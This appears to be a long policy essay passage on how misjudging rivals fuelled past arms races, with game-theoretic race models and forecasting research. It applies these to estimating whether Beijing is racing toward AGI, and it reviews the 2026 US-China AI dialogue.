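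Misjudgement was only part of the cause. Soviet biologists, led by Yuri Ovchinnikov, had told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and this brought money to a field that Stalin had ruined by supporting false theories of heredity. The generals also wanted the weapons. Even if everyone in Moscow had known that the Americans had stopped, some officials would probably have wanted to continue, because being the only country with such weapons could be an advantage.

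### How much of the building came from misjudgement?

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable to attack, thought that people had learned the wrong lesson from the missile gap. By the early 1970s, many believed that Americans habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then overreacted. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. In 1965, for example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the size of the American nuclear force, but it matched the American number of ICBMs within about five years.

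He also asked whether people meant a race in spending, launchers, warheads, explosive power or accuracy, since these had not all moved together. American spending on nuclear forces and the total explosive power of the arsenal had both fallen since the early 1960s. As the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts, he denied that there could be a race "between parties moving in quite different directions."

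Wohlstetter was right about the forecasts of the 1960s, and his finding shows that fear does not always inflate estimates. But he chose measures that suited his case. The United States had stopped adding ICBMs in 1967 and was putting several warheads on each one instead, so by the mid-1970s its force of just over 1,000 missiles carried about 2,200 warheads. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's forecasts since the mid-1970s had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. American estimates had therefore been too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again from the mid-1970s, apparently because analysts overcorrected for each mistake.

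Domestic politics explains much of the arms racing that misjudgement can't. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and after he took office the Air Force wanted several times as many missiles as it got. McNamara chose 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles partly because he didn't think Congress would accept fewer. Jervis describes a related argument that President Truman exaggerated the Soviet threat at the start of the Cold War to win public support, and that leaders then couldn't calm the public down.

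Misjudging rivals probably had its greatest effect on when these programmes began. The physicists needed the fear of a German bomb to get Roosevelt's attention, and Sputnik made missiles easy to fund. Once a programme had laboratories, factories and supporters in Congress or the Politburo, correcting the estimate did little to stop it. So a better estimate of a rival's beliefs is much more useful before a crash programme starts than afterwards.

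### A small game

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race or show restraint, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one government gets.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We show restraint | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

Both rivals would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The worst result for either is to hold back while the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody runs off to chase a hare.

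Let p be the probability that the rival races. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p. Racing is better only if

$$3 - 2p > 4 - 4p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the true probability is 0.3, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so the government should hold back. If it misjudges the probability as 0.6, it will think restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, and it will race. If both governments make this mistake, each gets 1, though both would have preferred mutual restraint, which would have given each of them 4.

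The government may never discover its mistake. It estimated a 60% chance that the rival would race, and the rival did, so the estimate looks good. This is a serious problem for judging analysts by their record, because acting on a false estimate can make it come true.

### How a few aggressors can start a race

In the small game, a race begins only if somebody misjudges the odds. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows that two governments can end up racing even if both calculate correctly and both are almost certainly peaceful. In the model, each government knows its own cost of arming but only how likely the other's possible costs are, and the two costs are independent. The game is a stag hunt unless one government's cost is so low that it would arm whatever the other did.

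For example, suppose a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Arming alone brings a gain of 0.4, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 10. Only governments with a cost below 0.4, or 5% of the possibilities, would arm whatever their rival did. Governments with slightly higher costs would then arm too, rather than face a 5% chance of losing 10. That raises the share that would arm to 11%, which frightens governments with still higher costs into arming. It then climbs to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

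The contagion stops if governments with low costs are so rare that the next group sees little to fear. It can't start if everyone knows one side's costs, because it requires each side to be uncertain about the other's. Here, better information about motives makes a race less likely.

Talking can also help, even though any government can send a friendly message and even an aggressive one wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send a friendly message. Governments in between send a hostile message and accept a higher risk of a race because they want to know what the other side will do. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, talk lowers the probability of a race from certainty to almost zero.

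A rival's public statements can be hard to interpret. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year, and Germany responded coldly. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep his navy to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect the limit for long. His agreement was weak evidence of his intentions, since a peaceful government would have agreed too. Xi's calls for cooperation on AI are weak evidence for the same reason, because a leadership might make them whether it wanted a deal or wanted America to slow down alone.

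### When better information is dangerous

Information about a rival's abilities can have the opposite effect from information about its motives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. Teams also dislike losing, a dislike termed enmity.

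The researchers compared three situations: nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team knows only its own skill, and everyone knows every team's skill. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster with two teams.

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, and a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, and a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster | 50% | 78% | 67% |

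In the top row, skill varies from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. In the bottom row, skill varies from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether skipping precautions would help. Full information is worst in the top row because two teams sometimes learn that they are nearly level, and the leader then drops its precautions to stay ahead.

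These results depend on a strong assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. They model two states, and the probability that state 1 wins is

$$P(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where k is each state's capability minus its spending on safety, and m is how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95% chance if m is 6.

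When both states learn each other's current capabilities, those that find they are far apart relax, while those that find they are close take more risks. The net effect depends on m, which measures how strongly a small lead decides the race. In the main example, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. In most cases the risk also rises with m itself, because cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead is more decisive. The danger is greater still if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, since each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

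Both models of technology races assume that every competitor wants to win and knows that the others do. They therefore don't cover the case where Washington learns that Beijing isn't racing. In the small game, that discovery would make restraint the better choice. An intelligence report that a rival's laboratories are only three months behind could make things worse. Governments might reasonably share evidence about their intentions while keeping quiet about how well their best models perform.

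Information about whether a rival has stopped also seems to help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that share the risk of a disaster, and each would prefer to stop if the others did. When the companies in the model can't reliably see who has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each carrying on while it waits for another to give up.

### Mistaken races and AI

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to argue that experts should make sure a rival is racing before they call for a crash programme. They think mistaken races are especially likely in AI because outsiders can't easily verify software. They cite Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, on how easily a country could fake an advance in AI. Other countries might then spend heavily to match something that didn't exist, as Americans did after Khrushchev's boasts.

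Belfield and Ruhl's evidence about China is out of date. In 2022 they could point to a comfortable American lead in research and to the large majority of Chinese doctoral students who stayed in America. Chinese models are now only months behind the best American ones, and far more of the top researchers work in China than in 2022. But the main question was always whether China has a crash programme, and its capability doesn't settle that. In 1942 Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists but no crash programme to build a bomb.

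Two cases can't show how often fears of a race are mistaken, and Belfield and Ruhl acknowledge that some crash programmes are justified. But their cases suggest that the people most worried about a technology can do the most to speed it up. Szilard had kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years because he feared what others would do with it. Someone who now works at an American AI company because a reckless rival might otherwise build transformative AI first is making a similar argument, and should want to know how good the evidence about that rival is.

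Mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI may also be harder to correct in time, because an AI race could be over sooner than either of these earlier mistakes was corrected. Allied physicists who feared a German bomb waited five years for the Alsos mission to show that Germany didn't have one, and belief in the missile gap lasted about four years before satellite images disproved it.

### Would the first to reach superintelligence win?

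The small game assumed that a country gains less from racing alone than from mutual restraint. That assumption fails if the first country to build superintelligence gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Changing the payoffs shows how much the game's outcome depends on this assumption.

Suppose that holding back while the rival races is worth −20 instead of 0, because the loser ends up at the winner's mercy. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the rival races is above 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The earlier estimate was a 10% chance that China's leaders hold the near-term view. If we treat that as the chance that they race, the same estimate implies that Washington should show restraint under the original payoffs and race under the new ones.

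Suppose also that racing alone yields 10, because the winner can dictate terms. Racing is now better whatever the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, Washington would gain nothing by estimating what Beijing believes, except a prediction of how hard Beijing will race. Friendly talk would not help either, because Baliga and Sjöström find that talk works only when both sides prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

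People who expect a decisive advantage usually argue that AI will make progress very fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, thinks automated researchers could compress decades of military research into a few years. A country that was six months ahead when this began might soon have weapons that were decades ahead, and armies with a lead that large have won very one-sided wars. The leading country's AI might also find ways into a rival's computers before the rival could defend them.

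In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, calls the AI race a false narrative that leads Washington to overspend and alienate its friends. He argues that even an intelligent machine would need data, tools and physical experiments to learn about the world, and that these take time. He also points out that Chinese companies come within two or three per cent of American ones on benchmark tests, despite spending far less.

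The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that AI could quickly produce new aircraft or submarines. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could provide an advantage in hacking, because an AI can test an attack on a copy of the software in seconds. The benchmark scores are weak evidence either way, because the argument from speed is about what happens after AI takes over the research.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest objection. Thompson quoted Matt Sheehan on how sceptical nuclear specialists are, and the size of China's arsenal helps explain why. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, so an attack that disabled 99% of them would leave six, enough to destroy several American cities. A president would have to trust an untested plan from a new machine to disable even more than that. Superintelligence might eventually invent ways to find hidden submarines or block missiles in flight,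 but the leading country would need time to build and deploy them, and its rival might notice.

A complete and immediate advantage therefore looks unlikely against a nuclear power, though a large, lasting advantage in cyberwarfare, industry and ordinary weapons is quite possible. In the small game, the loser's payoff might then be −3 instead of −20, and racing would be worthwhile only if the rival were more than 20% likely to race.

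None of these payoffs includes the chance of losing control of the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies the winner's advantage from nothing to everything. If the advantage is small, a selfish government has good reason to prefer a moratorium, because racing would risk a catastrophe for little gain. If coming second is as bad as the catastrophe, the risk deters the government much less.

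An analyst who has concluded that no decisive advantage exists would still need to know whether Xi thinks one exists, and whether he thinks Washington believes one exists.

### Missing a real racer

Governments have also made the opposite mistake, with worse results. Britain and France misread Hitler in the 1930s and let Germany rearm, and tens of millions of people died in the war that followed. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thinks that if the two countries had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when they were stronger and could have won fairly quickly and easily. In 1940 Joseph Goebbels remarked that Germany's enemies had let it slip through the "risky zone" until it was better armed than they were.

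Other misjudgments did less harm. In 1949 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. The surprise hurried President Truman into approving work on the hydrogen bomb, though the United States still had far more bombs. Americans also failed for years to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. They would have been poorly protected if the Soviet Union had used the weapons, but it never did.

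The harm depended largely on whether the country that had been fooled could still catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that a country that has fallen behind may itself be dangerous. In their model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But between bitter rivals, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a wider gap makes the race riskier. If Washington held back and discovered a Chinese crash programme late, it might drop its own precautions to catch up.

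For AI, the danger of restraint depends on how far a country would fall behind before it noticed that it had misjudged its rival. An American government that paused its largest training runs but kept its chips and engineers, and watched Chinese data centres closely, could probably resume within weeks. If it sold the chips and let the engineers leave, the same mistake about Beijing could set it back years.

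## Which ways of improving such estimates have been tested?

Psychologists have tested several ways of improving intelligence estimates, but nearly always on predictions of events, which could be checked against what happened. Nobody has tested them on estimates of what a foreign leadership believes. This matters because a government that shows restraint needs to notice quickly if it has misjudged its rival.

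### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Sherman Kent maintained that American estimates had been right in hundreds of cases, but he gave no count. David Mandel and Alan Barnes measured the accuracy of Canadian forecasts in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). They took 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa, and compared the probabilities its analysts had assigned with what happened. The forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes. The analysts' main fault was excessive caution, because events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted.

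This is a much better record than the failures over Cuba, India and Iraq would suggest. But it comes from a single unit, which Barnes had run and which was unusual in using numerical probabilities.

The largest test was a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams forecast about 500 world events. IARPA scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, so an 80% forecast for an event that happened scored 0.04, and lower scores were better. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

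The project gave volunteers about an hour of training in probability, which improved their scores by roughly 10%, and let some work in teams. It grouped the best 2% together as "superforecasters". It also averaged forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. Superforecasters reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had secret information, but the organisers pooled the two groups' forecasts in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

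Analysts can also use historical comparisons more carefully. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a method in which experts list past cases and rate how similar each is to the present before making a prediction. This method raised accuracy from 32% to 46% in predicting decisions in eight conflicts. An analyst who wanted to compare Xi with Khrushchev in 1962 could try it, but would still probably be wrong more often than right.

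### Trials of competing hypotheses

Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts fill in a matrix of evidence and explanations, has done poorly in controlled trials. In an early trial from 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use the procedure or to work as they liked on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts trained in the procedure skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. In a separate analysis of accuracy, the untrained group did slightly better. Martha Whitesmith of King's College London also tested whether the procedure reduced confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which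 information arrived, and found little benefit for either.

The procedure may address a bias that many analysts don't have. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a 2024 study, found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias even without training. In a companion experiment with 161 other people, Heuer's layout, which lists hypotheses across the top of a table, did not reduce bias, but listing them down the side did.

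Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts much more than the matrix did. Many had given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's numbers to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. Agencies could do the same for Beijing with very little effort, by asking several analysts separately for their probabilities on the three readings.

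In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticize agencies for teaching techniques that respected insiders recommended and that sounded sensible, without testing whether they worked. Finished reports are also hard to grade consistently. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used official American standards to grade 64 reports on made-up problems, and individual raters often disagreed. The researchers advise using at least three raters, so approval by a single supervisor is a weak safeguard for a report on Xi's beliefs.

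Two agencies can still use the matrix to see where they disagree, but an analyst shouldn't be more confident in a conclusion just because it was reached with a matrix.

### Why these results may not carry over

Tournament forecasters found out within months whether they had been right, so the Good Judgment Project could identify its best forecasters and the Canadian analysts could learn that they were too cautious. If nobody ever learns whether Xi expected AGI in 2026, nobody can tell which analysts are good at judging it.

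The questions were also easier because most had precedents and they looked only a short way ahead. Forecasters asked whether a president will stay in office through the year, for example, can look up how often presidents lose office. In earlier research, Tetlock found that experts' forecasts about events five years away were barely better than chance.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring, a partial substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. It rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. On questions whose answers later became known, it worked about as well as ordinary scoring. It might encourage careful work on Beijing's beliefs too, but if both groups are American and assume that Xi thinks as they do, the method will reward them for making the same mistake.

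### Five questions that will resolve

The alternative is to forecast events that would be more likely if Beijing held the near-term view. Kyle Chan's three signs of a race were a good start, but he set no dates or thresholds, so people can still argue about whether compute has become "centralised". The five indicators in the table should leave less room for argument. All the probabilities are invented, and the starting point is the earlier estimate of a 10% chance that Beijing holds the near-term view.

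| Event | Chance if the near-term reading is true | Chance if it is false | If it happens, 10% becomes | If it doesn't, 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027, a speech by Xi, a Politburo readout or a State Council document names 2032 or an earlier year for reaching AGI | 8% | 1% | 47% | 9% |
| By 31 December 2027, the central government forbids at least three leading laboratories to publish their training methods or model weights | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |
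| By 30 June 2027, at least 300,000 more Nvidia chips as powerful as the H200 enter mainland China | 35% | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| By 31 December 2027, the central government takes over a fifth of the AI compute of Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent for its own training project | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
| By 31 December 2027, at least 10 of the 31 researchers on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers have published nothing for a year | 25% | 10% | 22% | 8% |

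Each question needs rules for judging the answer. For the first, the text would have to compare AI with human ability, or use "artificial general intelligence" in its official English version, because the Chinese term alone could mean a chatbot. For the second, "leading laboratories" could be defined as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. An unpublished order should count only if two news organisations confirm it from separate sources, since most reports on the travel controls relied on Bloomberg.

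A publishing ban would probably also cause DeepSeek's researchers to stop publishing, so an analyst shouldn't count both as separate evidence. If none of the first four events happened in a year, and they were independent given Beijing's beliefs, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 4%, though the absence of any one event would change it only slightly.

Analysts can also work backwards from a forecast. Suppose skilled forecasters put the chance of the publishing ban at 22%. If p is the probability of the near-term reading, the table's figures imply

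$$0.22 = 0.40\,p + 0.10\,(1 - p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.4$$

The forecast would then imply a 40% chance of the near-term reading, four times the estimate here. But if other leaders would ban publication 18% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the same forecast would imply only an 18% chance. Tournaments can improve the 22% forecast, but they can't supply the probabilities of a ban under each reading, which still depend on someone's understanding of Chinese politics.

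### Unofficial meetings

The simplest way to learn what someone believes is to ask them. Chinese and Western scientists have met for years to discuss AI's dangers, and policy experts hold similar talks. In October 2026, specialists at the Brookings Institution in Washington discussed how to make official dialogue on AI practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

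These meetings can show what well-connected scientists think and which arguments persuade them, but the Cold War suggests that leaders' views can be very different. At a 1964 Pugwash conference, part of a series that brought together scientists from both blocs, Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and some Soviet scientists came to agree. But when Robert McNamara made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he angrily rejected it. The two countries limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. An analyst who had listened to the scientists in 1967 would have misjudged Kosygin but got a fair idea of where Soviet policy might go.

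Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in 2026 meeting people who spoke on condition of anonymity. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, he reports that nobody he met described AI as a race, though one person worried that there could be war. This is some evidence of what those people think, but Chinese experts who talk to foreign podcasters are probably more open to cooperation than those who don't, and the travel controls keep some of the best-informed people at home. China's leaders would also be glad for visitors to hear that they weren't racing even if they were.

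Shared vocabulary can also mislead. Qian argues that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has, chips in America and factories in China, so neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building. An American and a Chinese scientist could agree that AGI is coming but mean different machines. Asking each of them when they expect AGI and what they expect it to do would help.

### The official talks

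American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. They held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' arrangements for trade talks when Scott Bessent met He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade setting does not show that Beijing sees AI as a commercial matter, because Bessent represented Washington in the same talks and fears a Chinese superintelligence more than most American officials do.

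After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

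Those details could reveal what each side believes about AI. If Chinese negotiators asked for a warning whenever an American model began improving itself without human help, that would show that somebody senior took recursive self-improvement seriously. If they asked only about hacking, they might see AI as an ordinary, if dangerous, technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The abilities each side tests for would show what it fears.

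Either government could stage all of this. Officials could present a list of worries that scientists had drafted and no leader had read, or ask about self-improvement to find out how far American laboratories had got. A request is better evidence of what a government believes if the government has to give something up in return. For example, negotiators who wanted alerts about self-improving models would have to offer the same alerts about their own.

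### What Trump and Xi agreed

The published accounts of the 2026 meetings match on some points and differ on others.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence", September | Agreed | No mention; the text uses "AI" |
| Guardrails, November | Trump said the leaders had agreed on some | No mention; Xi called for closer coordination on security risks |
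| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent said the leaders had agreed | No mention; Xi said AI must stay under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September announcements. They are almost identical, but the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". Even if Xi agreed to the new name, his officials didn't use it in their announcement.

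Trump and Xi were already describing China's position differently. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before. The phrase was diplomatically useful whatever Xi believed, and he used it again in November.

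Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only detail, saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. Trump also rejected global rules for AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

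In Xinhua's record of the meeting, reprinted in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The record contains nothing about guardrails or military AI.

The missing military pledge is more informative than most omissions because Beijing had published a similar one before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries. Most likely, Trump and Xi discussed the subject without settling on a text. Xi may also have agreed to something narrower than Bessent described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and matching statements there would be much better evidence of an agreement.

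Even a firm pledge to keep humans in charge of drones would be weak evidence of when Xi expects AGI, because today's drones are reason enough to want that control.

### Should a government tell its rival what it believes?

Officials who discuss AGI with a rival government also reveal their own views of it. If American officials ask Beijing to plan for superintelligence by 2030, they may persuade Chinese leaders to negotiate, but they may also convince leaders who had never thought the matter urgent that they are losing the most important race of the century.

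Dean Ball was relieved that Beijing didn't seem to expect AGI soon, but feared what would happen if it changed its mind. In an interview quoted by Qian, he said that the later a country is to something, "the higher the cost you have to pay". Chinese leaders who recognized AGI's importance late, with few good options left, might turn to sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan. American leaders who believed this could reasonably decide to keep quiet and hope that Beijing didn't change its mind.

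It has become difficult for the United States to keep quiet about what it expects from AI, because the heads of American AI companies publish their forecasts and Trump puts "super intelligence" in the titles of executive orders. But Beijing lacks a reason to believe that American officials mean it, since Chinese commentators tend to treat such talk as hype or as an excuse for containing China. A private, detailed briefing might change that, which would make it both the most promising option and the riskiest.

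Ball's reasoning can also support openness. If Beijing is likely to recognize the importance of transformative AI anyway, and late recognition is the most dangerous kind, it would be safer for this to happen while there is time to negotiate. Waiting makes sense only if Washington expects to use the time to make AI safer or to build a lead so large that China's reaction no longer matters. Relying on such a lead is a gamble because China has nuclear weapons.

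Labenz makes a different case for openness. He wants the two countries to keep using similar chips and methods because he thinks competition could turn into war if neither could judge what the other's AI can do. That is a good argument against surprises, but the models of technology races suggest that it may be safer to be open about plans and fears than about test scores.

Openness is also easier for the stronger side. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the proposal as spying, and photographs would have shown how few bombers he had. Beijing might also refuse inspections to conceal weakness, so a refusal would be weak evidence that it was hiding an AGI programme.

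### What American agencies have said

American intelligence agencies have published very little about foreign AGI programmes. In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could achieve that ambition by selling cheap, popular models. The agencies did not say whether Xi Jinping expected AGI.

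Congress has since asked a more direct question in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must study how AI might develop into AGI, assess what America's adversaries are doing to pursue it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee could meet the requirement to assess adversaries by counting chips and laboratories, without estimating what any foreign leader believes. Its members will also be defence officials, and Joseph Nye found the Pentagon's analysts more pessimistic than most.

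A Chinese analyst can also learn from the law that Congress wants the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, and may wonder whether Washington expects it soon. Congress ordered a study but gave no date for AGI, much as China's planners promised only to "explore" paths to it.
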